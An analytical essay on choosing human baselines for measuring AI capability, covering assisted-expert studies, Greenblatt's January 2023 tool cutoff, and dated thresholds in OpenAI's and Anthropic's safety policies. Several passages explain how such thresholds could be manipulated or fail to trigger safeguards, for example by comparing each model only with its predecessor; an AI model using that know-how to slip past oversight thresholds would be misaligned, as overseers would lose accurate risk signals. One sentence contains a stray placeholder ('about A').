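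In forecasting, with the same access to AI, some people have done much better than the AI alone and others much worse. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had 77 students and other adults forecast real events that people were also betting on in an online prediction market. She scored their forecasts by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, multiplied by 100, so lower is better and answering 50% to everything scores 25.

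People without AI scored 14.7, while the four AI models by themselves averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the 42 people who had access to a model into three groups according to how they had used it:

| How they used the model | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer with little thought of their own | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Went back and forth with it, each contributing something | 9 | 3.8 |

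Across all 42 people, the average error was 13.6, only slightly lower than without AI and far higher than the AI's error alone. The nine people who went back and forth with the model had a lower error than any of the four models alone. The nine who used it to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The largest group fits the self-comparison argument worst. More than half of the people with a model mostly deferred to it, so they should have scored about A, the models' score alone. Instead their error was 10.4, when even the weakest model alone had an error of 7.1. Perhaps they asked worse questions than Ming did when she tested the models, or changed the answers more than their label suggests.

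This was a pilot study with very small groups, and Ming sorted people into them after the fact, so we can't conclude that the way they used the model caused the differences in accuracy. Participants also didn't have to be expert forecasters.

People with business experience still did worse than the best AI model in another forecasting contest. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of AI models to predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The rank correlation between forecasts and results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was at most 0.45 for the humans and 0.74 for the best model. Teams of humans and AI didn't beat that model.

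### Persuasion

Research on persuasion shows how having access to an AI's answers differs from being allowed to use them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, changed people's views on political issues in online chats. The AI changed those views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

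The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They had to write their own messages in the next round, and the AI still won by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages about as long as the debaters', written at about the same speed. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

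The study had no group of debaters who could use the AI during a conversation. If it had, a debater could have pasted in the AI's replies and presumably matched most of its performance without becoming more persuasive herself, and any remaining gap might have depended on how quickly she could copy and paste.

### Chess

Chess players have worked with computers for longer than any of the people in these experiments, and computers now play better than they do. In 1997, when the best programs and the best humans were about equal, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer during the games. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov's greater skill mattered less when both players had a computer to catch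 tactical errors.

By 2005 the best chess programs were stronger than any human, but people could still improve on them. That year the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computer help, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters. Their advantage was knowing how to direct the programs and when to trust them.

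Human-computer teams kept their lead over computers for at least another couple of years. People disagree about when they lost it. Some think humans had little left to contribute by about 2010, while others point out that teams were still winning more games than programs playing alone at a freestyle event in 2014. It's hard to settle this from results alone, because a team that can choose between several programs, or that has more computing power, may win without its human members contributing any chess skill.

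People often date the end of the human contribution in chess to December 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself. Some correspondence players, who have days for each move and are allowed to use computers, would say that they still contribute. But nearly all top-level correspondence games are now draws, so it is hard to show that any of them do.

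So the date at which computers surpassed human players differs by up to about twelve years depending on the baseline. Computers were ahead of unaided humans by 2005, but they may not have caught up with humans using computers until 2017. After they caught up, the assisted baseline stopped being informative. Chess programs are much stronger today than they were in 2017, but so is anyone who copies their moves, so comparing the two would miss all of that progress.

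### How misjudging the AI changes the result

An expert can misjudge an AI by trusting it too much or too little, and the two mistakes have different effects on the comparison.

If the expert trusts the AI too much, she accepts wrong answers that she could have corrected. This reduces G, but not below zero, so over-reliance alone can at worst leave her tied with the AI. The AI can win only if she fails tasks that it would have solved. She would usually do this by overriding correct answers, though Ming's results suggest that she might also get worse answers out of the AI than other people would. Over-reliance then leaves her with fewer gains to offset those losses.

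Experience only partly protects experts from over-relying on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 80% to 20%.

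An AI that made those suggestions would have scored zero on the 12 mammograms, so the experienced radiologists still corrected nearly half of its mistakes, though they could have corrected about four-fifths. The researchers deliberately chose when the suggestions would be wrong, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions at work.

Experts and AI can also combine badly even when nobody misjudges an answer. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reports on a study of beauty product adverts. Adverts made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks, but adverts that human experts made and AI then edited did worse than the experts' unedited work. The researchers didn't test having humans edit the AI's adverts, which might have turned out quite differently.

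So a comparison between an AI and an assisted expert measures how well the two work together as well as the AI's capability. For example, the two medical trials both used versions of GPT-4 on the same kind of case, and the AI alone scored about 90% in the first and 87% or 90% in the second. It beat the physicians who had access to it by about 14 points in the first trial, but there was no statistically significant difference in the second. The AI's performance had hardly changed, but the physicians in the second trial had a better way of working with it, and perhaps more experience with chatbots. If a threshold required an AI to beat assisted physicians, GPT-4 would have crossed it in the first trial but not in the second.

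A threshold like this would also be easy to manipulate. A developer who wanted to announce that its AI had surpassed experts could recruit people who had never used it. If crossing the threshold would trigger expensive safety measures, the developer could instead train the experts for a month and give them an interface that made the AI's mistakes easy to spot.

A hospital deciding whether doctors should review an AI's diagnoses needs to measure how well the doctors and the AI perform together. But measuring the AI's own capability requires a human score that doesn't rise whenever the AI improves. Barring the expert from using the AI under test won't help much if she can use last month's version, so Greenblatt excludes every AI released after a certain date.

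## Fixing the expert's tools at a date

At least four rules could govern an expert's tools. The expert could have no AI, any AI except the one under test, AIs one generation older than the one under test, or, under Greenblatt's cut-off, only the AIs that existed at a stated date.

### Four rules on the same test

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and an expert working alone solves 40. A company releases one new model a year. The 2023 model solves 40 tasks, the 2024 model 50, the 2025 model 60 and the 2026 model 70. Assume that an expert with access to a model always solves three more tasks than the model alone, and that a rival company always sells a model that solves one task fewer than the first company's newest. The table gives the new model's lead over the expert under each rule.

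| What the expert may use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Any AI except the one under test | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| The company's previous model | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The 2023 model | 7 | 17 | 27 |

If the expert can use any AI except the one under test, she picks the rival company's, which is nearly as good, so the near-tie from the self-comparison problem returns. The new model in 2026 solves 20 more tasks than the new model in 2024, but its lead over the expert is the same. If the rival went out of business, that lead would immediately rise from −2 to 7, because the expert would have to use last year's model.

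If experts use AI from one generation earlier, the new AI keeps a steady lead of seven tasks, but that lead measures only the latest generation's improvement. It also depends on what the company calls a generation. If the company released each year's ten-task improvement as five updates of two tasks each, an expert using the previous update would beat the newest AI by one task.

Banning AI altogether does show the improvement, but it is hard to decide what to ban. People in the 1950s used the term "automatic programming" for what compilers do, which is to turn a program into machine instructions, a job programmers once did by hand. Google has used a language model to interpret searches since 2019, and in 2024 it began putting AI-written answers above some of its results. A ban on "AI" might or might not cover all of these. The organisers of the FrontierMath competition allowed the internet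 but not generative AI. This is a sensible rule, but it gets harder to enforce as more of the internet includes generative AI.

With a stated date, nobody has to decide whether a compiler is AI, because the expert can use any tool that existed by then. The rule also tracks progress almost as well as a complete ban does, since the expert's tools add the same three tasks to her score every year. But it works only if the tools of that date weren't already good enough to replace the expert.

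### What January 2023 lets in

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. An expert with January 2023 tools therefore has the original ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that went on general sale in June 2022. She doesn't have GPT-4, later models that reason at length before they answer, or agents that can carry out a long programming job.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* words the cutoff slightly differently in two footnotes. The one on the acceleration scale refers to AI systems "publicly available in January 2023", while the one on TEDAI has only "available by January 2023". OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so under the second wording an OpenAI employee could claim that GPT-4 was available to them. Greenblatt presumably meant public availability in both places.

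He gives reasons for having a date but none for choosing this one. For programming, it probably doesn't matter much. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) provides a way to estimate how much. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the current coding uplift at AI companies at 2, meaning that AI makes their programmers twice as fast. He also thinks that the excess over 1 is doubling every five months. If we run this backwards, the uplift *m* months before August 2026 was

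u = 1 + 2^(−m/5).

| Date of the programmer's tools | Estimated uplift over no AI |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.003 |
| January 2024 | 1.01 |
| January 2025 | 1.07 |
| January 2026 | 1.38 |
| August 2026 | 2.00 |

On these figures, moving the cut-off from January 2023 to January 2024 would make the programmer about 1% faster, while moving it from January to August 2026 would make her 45% faster. The early values are surely too low, because Kokotajlo meant the doubling time as an estimate for the present, and Copilot must have helped some people by more than 0.3%. The 2026 value is also uncertain. He treats 1.04 as "something like a lower bound", based on a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 and probably underestimated it. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, but he suspects that the employees overestimated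 it.

But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Which month's AI tools the expert has hardly matters until the tools help a lot. After that, every month matters, and people also disagree about how much the tools help. Fixing the tools at an early date avoids both problems.

Chess is different, because programs had overtaken the best players long before 2023. A grandmaster with January 2023 tools can copy every move from Stockfish, a free program far stronger than any human. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, describes a player who does this as "pure deadweight", although she can still draw. To strictly dominate her, an AI must therefore beat Stockfish, and since games between top programs are mostly draws, it might never do so convincingly. For chess, a cutoff date that serves the same purpose as January 2023 does for programming would have to fall before about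 1997.

TEDAI requires dominance only in "virtually all" tasks, so a few exceptions like chess don't matter. This is simpler than setting a separate date for each field, just before its software became good enough to defer to. Separate dates would be more exact, but the definition would need a long list of them, and people would argue about many.

It might be better to leave such tasks out, since TEDAI is meant to mark human obsolescence. In chess, people were already obsolete by January 2023, at least for winning games, and whether a new AI can beat Stockfish doesn't change that. The tasks that matter are those where a January 2023 expert could still improve on January 2023 software.

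### What else the date could freeze

Greenblatt's date applies only to AI systems. Newer AI can still affect the comparison through any of the expert's other resources, which include knowledge, methods, training and time.

The cutoff date should probably not apply to published knowledge. If a cancer specialist couldn't read anything published since January 2023, a 2026 AI would beat her on questions about a drug approved in 2025 only because it had read more recent work. But some of what experts read will come from AI. If an AI solves an open problem in mathematics and its developer posts the proof online, a mathematician who looks it up is deferring to the AI as much as if she had asked it directly. A workable compromise is to let experts read anything except answers to the test's tasks. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) suggested a similar precaution for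 the AI, which was to train it only on data that predates the test questions.

Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to restrict the expert's knowledge much further, so that she would start each task knowing only things that appear several times on the internet. Otherwise the physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second using intuitions he had built up over years, and the comparison would count all that work as one second. Ngo replied that such questions are unfair because they are chosen to fit one expert's past research, and that an AI would know plenty about the wider subject that the expert didn't. Both were writing about very short tasks, where stored knowledge matters most. An expert given a month has time to learn much of what she needs.

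Methods are harder to handle than facts because some need a recent AI to carry them out. If an AI discovers a faster algorithm, anyone can use it afterwards without AI, so it can count as published knowledge. But one reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that companies train reasoning models partly by having other AIs generate data and grade answers. Without those AIs, this training might not work at all, and making the employees twice as fast might not make up for the loss. In that case, GPT-4.1, or whichever model a company used for this, would already count as more than a "2x AI", even if it barely helped anyone with their daily work.

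Greenblatt answered that he meant only the acceleration of work that employees would do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The reader then noted that the narrower definition could instead exclude a dangerous AI, one that was mediocre at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing training environments that AI progress accelerated sharply. One of them suggested counting an AI if it either doubled the speed of ordinary work or made overall AI progress more than 1.5 times as fast. That would include the dangerous case, but the second condition doesn't involve a human expert.

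Limiting experts to the tools of an earlier date doesn't restore the skills they had then. A grandmaster who has trained against computers for twenty years keeps what she learned from them when she plays without one. Experts may also lose skills they no longer practise. So a 2026 expert with 2023 tools could be better or worse than a 2023 expert.

A fixed date is harder to apply to long tasks. A well-funded team with January 2023 tools and a year to work could train a better AI and use it for the rest of the task. OpenAI released such an AI within two months. Forbidding the team to build AIs would exclude AI research, which is one of the tasks TEDAI is meant to cover. The rule could instead let people build new AIs but not use them for other work, though Greenblatt's definition doesn't address this.

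### Wages and computing prices

An example shows why Greenblatt gave up his original cost condition, "2x cheaper". Suppose an expert charges $1,000 for a piece of work and the AI does it for $400, so the AI passes. Employers switch to AI, experts compete for the remaining work, and their fee drops to $700. Demand for computing power also grows, which raises the AI's cost to $600. The AI now costs 86% as much as the expert and fails, although it does the same work with the same amount of computation. Greenblatt's argument has two exceptions. Wages may be slow to fall, and employers may keep paying extra for people in jobs that depend on trust.

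His proposed repair keeps the human's tools fixed but takes prices from earlier trends. The AI passes again if those trends would have put the expert's fee at $1,050 and the AI's computing cost at $350. The repair doesn't use January 2023 prices because computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so those prices would make every later AI look more expensive than it is, for reasons unrelated to automation.

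This repair requires someone to choose the trend, which is hard because demand for AI already affects the cost of computing power. An economist who fits the trend to data from before 2020 could get quite a different answer from one who includes later years. The factor of five that Greenblatt adopted in the post avoids this problem. If the expert costs $700, an AI could cost up to $3,500 and still pass, so ordinary market adjustment shouldn't disqualify it. However, the condition then no longer requires the AI to be cheaper than the expert.

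### Moving the AI instead of the expert

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model keeps the human baseline fixed by applying its test, automating 95% of US remote jobs, to an AI "dropped into the present day". The AI needn't do all of these jobs at once, since there might not be enough computing power, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

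An advantage of this approach is that people are already doing these jobs, so we can find out what they pay. It also deals with tasks that only make sense at a particular time. Whether somebody can build a successful company, for instance, depends on the market and the competitors as well as on ability, and a founder with 2023 tools in a 2030 market would be competing against firms with 2030 tools. Putting the AI into today's market avoids that mismatch.

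But the date meant by "the present day" can change. The AI Futures Project published this definition on 31 December 2025 and updated its forecasts on 2 April and 16 August 2026. If readers take "the present day" to mean the date each edition was published, the jobs change between editions. On Kokotajlo's figures, AI tools made a programmer about 1.4 times as fast in December and twice as fast in August. To replace her in August, the AI has to replace a programmer who gets about 40% more done in a day than she did in December.

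The set of jobs changes too. As AI takes over the easiest remote jobs, they drop out of the total, and the AI has to automate 95% of the harder ones that remain. Growth in computing power makes the threshold easier to reach. If the country's supply doubles, the half available to the AI doubles too, so it can use more on each job. The two effects would cancel out only by luck.

The August update corrects a closely related problem. The Project's forecasting model had treated the present rate of AI progress as a human-only baseline, as though people were achieving it without AI, because that was easier to simulate. The update drops this approximation as "increasingly false", since AIs have begun to speed up the research noticeably. Keeping it would have made the model predict milestones too early.

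The short definition of TED-AI hasn't changed to match. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update both still compare a TED-AI with top human experts without giving a date for the experts' tools. The December model's definition of the automated coder was more careful. It also placed the AI in the present day, but compared it with coders who have no AI. The TED-AI definition could replace "the present day" with "31 December 2025". This would hold the jobs and the computing power constant, but it would also give the workers the AI tools of late 2025, which are much stronger than those of January 2023.

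### Experts with a time limit

An earlier approach fixes the expert's time but doesn't specify her tools. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. For example, a one-month AGI beats experts who have a month.

Ngo doesn't mention AI tools. His examples assume ordinary software and the internet, since the one-minute tasks include looking up facts and blurring an image in Photoshop, and the one-hour tasks include online errands. In early 2023 there was little reason to be more specific.

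The omission matters more now, because an hour with AI can produce much more than an hour without it. If AI makes an expert u times as fast at everything, her output in time t equals an unaided expert's output in time u × t. So an AI that just matches two hours of unaided work is a two-hour AGI against unaided experts, but only a one-hour AGI against experts whose tools double their speed. If the AI later matches four unaided hours, its abilities have doubled on Ngo's scale, but it is still a one-hour AGI against experts whose tools by then make them four times as fast.

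One of Ngo's predictions has this problem. He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025, AI would "beat any human on any computer task" that a typical white-collar worker could do in ten minutes. With 2023 software, a ten-minute task might be tidying a spreadsheet. By the end of 2025, a worker could use the same ten minutes to have a chatbot analyse the whole spreadsheet and write a report on it. Two people could therefore agree on what the AI had done but disagree about whether the prediction came true, because they assumed the worker had different tools.

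The gap widens with longer tasks. In one second nobody has time to consult a chatbot, so tools make almost no difference. In a month, an expert could hand over most of the job to AI. Ngo also extends the idea to "(t,n)-AGIs", which beat any group of n people working together for time t, and says he typically thinks of superintelligence as one that could beat all 8 billion of us working for a year. Some of those people would presumably spend the year building better AI, whatever tools they started with.

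Greenblatt dislikes t-AGI for other reasons. He isn't confident that task length matters most, and he doesn't know how to measure t, even in principle. He still offers rough conversions, with question marks, of about four hours for a 3x AI, two days for a 10x AI and more than a year for TEDAI. His scale has a baseline fixed at a date and t-AGI doesn't, so the conversions will hold over time only if Ngo's experts are also limited to early-2023 tools.

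### A person who doesn't exist

The main objection to a dated baseline is that it eventually describes a hypothetical person. In 2030, nobody at the top of a profession will be working with 2030 knowledge and January 2023 software. We could ask real experts to work without their newer tools, but they would be out of practice with the old ones, and some of those are no longer available. ChatGPT, for example, runs on a different model than it did in January 2023. Two people who disagreed about what the hypothetical expert would score might have no way to settle it.

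Readers of the AI Futures Project have made a similar complaint about its automated coder milestone. The April 2026 version is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader objected that this is "a purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces". A company that made either choice would fall behind its competitors, so even running the experiment wouldn't show which choice was worse. The Project admitted the weakness, asked whether the reader had a better idea, and said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

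That defence is fair, but a stronger one is that a fixed baseline lets us compare results from different years. On the test at the start of this section, the AI's lead over an expert with the 2023 model grows from 7 tasks to 27, which matches its improvement of 20 tasks. An expert with last year's model is someone we could hire, but the AI's lead over them stays at 7 despite that improvement. Economists accept the same trade-off when they report incomes in constant prices. Nobody can shop at 2015 prices today, but using them lets us tell a rise in living standards from a rise in prices.

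Economists also update the base year from time to time, and updating expert baselines the same way would help. While an old baseline can still be tested, researchers could have experts attempt the same tasks with both the old and new tools, and publish the difference. Later results against the new baseline could then be converted to the old one, at least roughly. The conversion would be least reliable for tasks that nobody could do with the old tools, because an expert score of zero gives no basis for converting.

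The objection also matters more when the AI is close to the threshold. If an AI solves 95 tasks, it makes no difference whether the hypothetical expert would have solved 41 or 45. If it solves 43, that difference determines whether it has crossed the threshold, and nobody can test the expert to find out. A forecaster can tolerate this uncertainty, because a few tasks either way might move the predicted date by only a few months. But a company that has promised to add safeguards when its AI crosses the threshold has to decide whether it has done so.

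## Dated baselines in AI developers' safety policies

Two of the companies that have made such promises also use dated baselines, though neither uses January 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards, compares a model's help with weapons with that of the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research with that of researchers in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares the pace of AI progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024.

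### A novice with the tools of 2021

OpenAI's framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI compares this assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It doesn't explain why it chose that year, but 2021 was the last full year before ChatGPT was released.

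OpenAI's rule for deciding which risks to track also refers to 2021. A risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as its example of existing tools.

Because the cut-off is given only as 2021, it is unclear whether the novice has AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind released in July of that year. That probably doesn't matter, because few novices could do much with it. The date could matter more for the Critical threshold, which a model can reach by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI gives no date for that expert's tools. If she could already have developed the threat with last year's AI, it is unclear whether this year's model "enables" her to do so.

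### How small steps add up

The main reason to tie a misuse baseline to a specific date is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a 5% chance of producing a working weapon, and a company has promised strong safeguards for any model that adds more than 10 percentage points to this chance. The company then releases five generations of models, each adding 4 points.

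| Generation | Novice's chance of success | Added since the previous generation | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 13% | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 17% | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 21% | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 25% | 4 | 20 |

If the company compares each model with the one before, no model ever reaches its limit, even after twenty generations, when the novice would succeed 85% of the time. The third generation passes the limit if the company instead compares it with the tools of 2021.

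Small steps are also much harder to detect. Suppose the company runs a trial comparing novices who have the new model with novices who have the baseline tools, and wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. It would need about 1,250 people in each group to tell the third generation from the second, but only about 46 to tell the fifth generation from the tools of 2021. A company that compared each new model with the previous one, using 50 people per group, could accurately report "no significant uplift" every time while a novice's chance of success rose fivefold.

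A dated baseline is less useful once a model has crossed the threshold. The third, fourth and fifth generations all count as High, although the third adds 12 points and the fifth adds 20. The company can use the threshold to decide when to introduce strong safeguards, but not how much stronger they should become.

### The case for marginal risk

Others argue that a developer should consider marginal risk, the risk its own release adds to the risk that already exists. Suppose that before the developer releases its fifth generation, a rival releases a model as good as the fourth for anyone to download. Criminals can now get 16 of the 20 points without the developer's help, so the fifth generation adds at most 4.

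Strong safeguards on the fifth generation would therefore prevent at most 4 points of risk. They would still cost the company as much to run as before and block some legitimate questions from biologists. If those biologists switch to the rival's model, the company loses customers to a less careful developer. A company using a dated baseline would miss this because it would attribute the full 20 points to the new model.

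This argument is stronger if the rival's model will stay available. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But if the rival runs its model as an online service, it could add safeguards at any time, and then the company's unprotected model would account for the whole 20 points. So a developer's baseline should include only the help that criminals are likely to keep.

OpenAI uses both approaches, at different stages. It judges a model's capability against 2021 tools, so a rival's release can't stop a model from being High. The release can, however, change the safeguards that OpenAI requires. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, but only if it

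- finds that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- acknowledges the adjustment publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This seems the right way round. OpenAI keeps measuring the total increase in capability, and it can still respond to what criminals already have.

The conditions could still let risk accumulate. OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase. If 4 points isn't meaningful, five developers could each release a model 4 points more dangerous than the last, each citing the previous release, and the total would rise by 20 points. Being more protective than the other developer doesn't help much if that developer does nothing. Public acknowledgement may be the most useful of the three conditions, because it lets outsiders add up the adjustments.

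### OpenAI's researchers of 2024

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses a later baseline, which is what its researchers could do in 2024. A model is High if it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would.

Researchers in 2024 already had chatbots and coding assistants, so they were assisted experts. This has little effect on the baseline, because by Kokotajlo's figures in the last section, the tools of January 2025 made a programmer only about 7% faster. It is harder to apply the threshold to researchers who joined OpenAI after 2024, since they have no 2024 baseline there. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the threshold at least isn't too high, because models below it aren't frightening in this area.

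A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It can also do so by causing a generational improvement, such as the one from the o1 model to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

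The first route has no dated baseline. OpenAI doesn't specify which scientists the agent must surpass or what tools those scientists have, and an agent could surpass scientists working without AI long before it surpassed scientists using agents.

The second route uses 2024 as its baseline, but it is unclear how long a generation took that year. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation used to take about 20 weeks. The full releases of o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025 were 19 weeks apart, but the preview of o1 in September 2024 and the announcement of o3 that December were only 14 weeks apart. A fifth of 19 weeks is 3.8 weeks and a fifth of 14 is 2.8, so a company that produced a new generation every three and a half weeks would meet the condition by the first measure but not the second.

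*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, another forum post, makes a more general version of this complaint. OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, said how to tell when two improvements are equivalent, or specified how long "several months" is. The post also objects that the threshold comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could build up before it is reached. That figure is right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace is 35 months of progress. OpenAI could reply that the superhuman agent condition might be met sooner, but that condition is vaguer.

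The post's last objection is that OpenAI certifies itself. In the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked area with no external evaluators. The proposed remedy is for an independent body to order a halt once AI can complete tasks that take people two months, with a 50% success rate. This threshold would be easier to check than a "generational improvement", but somebody would still have to establish which tasks take people two months, and whether those people may use AI.

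### What Anthropic wants to see doubled

Anthropic's AI research threshold used to be defined partly by comparison with people. In March 2025, according to the policy's change log, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for dramatically accelerating the growth of effective computing power. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force, AI R&D-4. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't, but conceded that such judgements were more subjective than it would like.

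Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy defined the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from April 2026, specifies that Anthropic means the rate at which capabilities improve. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but its summary of changes lists no further revision to the AI research threshold.

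The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar threshold for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, but it didn't specify which years count as historical. If they come to include 2026, the baseline will include progress that AI has already sped up, and further acceleration will look smaller than it is.

Anthropic described its April change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy. But doubling researchers' productivity is much easier than doubling progress, and Greenblatt's work on AI R&D labour acceleration can be used to estimate how much easier.

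### From faster labour to faster progress

Labour acceleration is the speed-up that staff with January 2023 tools would need to match the benefit of newer AI. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software and that faster labour affects only this part. He also assumes that a quarter of the gain is lost because researchers run short of computing power for their experiments. If L is the labour acceleration, then

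progress = 0.4 × (0.75 × (L − 1) + 1) + 0.6.

For example, suppose AI makes labour three times as fast. Losing a quarter of the gain of 2 leaves 1.5, so software improves 2.5 times as fast. Two-fifths of 2.5 is 1, and adding the unaffected 0.6 gives 1.6. If labour is L times as fast, the formula simplifies to 1 + 0.3 × (L − 1), so each further unit of labour acceleration adds 0.3 to the pace of progress.

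Greenblatt suggests another starting guess, the square root of the labour multiplier. The last column of the table applies this to the software part.

| Labour acceleration | Progress if a quarter of the gain is lost | Progress with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 3x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 4.3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 12x | 4.3x | 2.0x |

Doubling researchers' productivity makes progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, as Anthropic's threshold now requires, AI would have to make researchers 4.3 times as productive according to the first method, or about 12 times according to the second.

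The first method probably overestimates progress at high levels of acceleration, and Greenblatt doesn't use it there. For a 10x AI, it gives 3.7x progress, but he estimates about 3.2x, which implies that 39% of the gain is lost instead of 25%. He explained to a commenter that computing power becomes a tighter constraint as labour speeds up, so, as with tax brackets, the fourth doubling of labour loses more than the first.

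Greenblatt prefers to measure labour because progress depends on much besides what the AI can do. The same AI might double progress at a company with plenty of spare computing power and barely change it at one without. This is a good reason for a researcher describing AIs to measure labour, but it is less persuasive for a safety policy, because the danger is that new capabilities will arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them, and that depends on progress.

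### When training itself runs on AI

Labour acceleration is hard to estimate when AIs help to train new models, because nobody knows how much faster researchers would have to work to make up for losing the AIs' help. As the last section described, Greenblatt responded to this objection by counting only work that employees would otherwise or typically do. He could hardly count all use of AI-generated data, because that would include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks.

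Greenblatt also offered a narrower measure, limited to research engineering. By this measure, a 3x AI is as useful for that work as making the company's research engineers three times as productive. In principle, a trial could test this by comparing engineers with and without the AI. He thinks this measure is more straightforward in the short term but will be less meaningful later. The reader who had raised the objection eventually accepted the limit to employees' usual work as imprecise but "probably kind of reasonable for now".

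The objection also applies to OpenAI's High threshold, because someone has to judge what researchers would achieve with only their 2024 tools. It applies to Anthropic's threshold too if progress doubles and Anthropic wants to know whether AI was responsible. People can observe the two rates of progress that the threshold compares, but to attribute the doubling to AI, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI.

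### What Anthropic and METR found in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Within two months Anthropic declared the threshold met.

Much of the new evidence came from METR, an evaluation organisation that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Researchers put AI's share at about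 80%, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

METR's figure of 1.9 is just short of Anthropic's threshold, but the two use different baselines. METR's runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi, and the one in Anthropic's policy runs from 2018 to 2024. If progress was already 20% faster in METR's period than in the policy's, the new pace is 1.9 × 1.2, or about 2.3 times the policy's baseline. If only 80% of the increase METR measured was due to AI, then AI raised the pace to 1.72 times METR's baseline. With the same models, the first adjustment puts Anthropic over the threshold and the second leaves it below.

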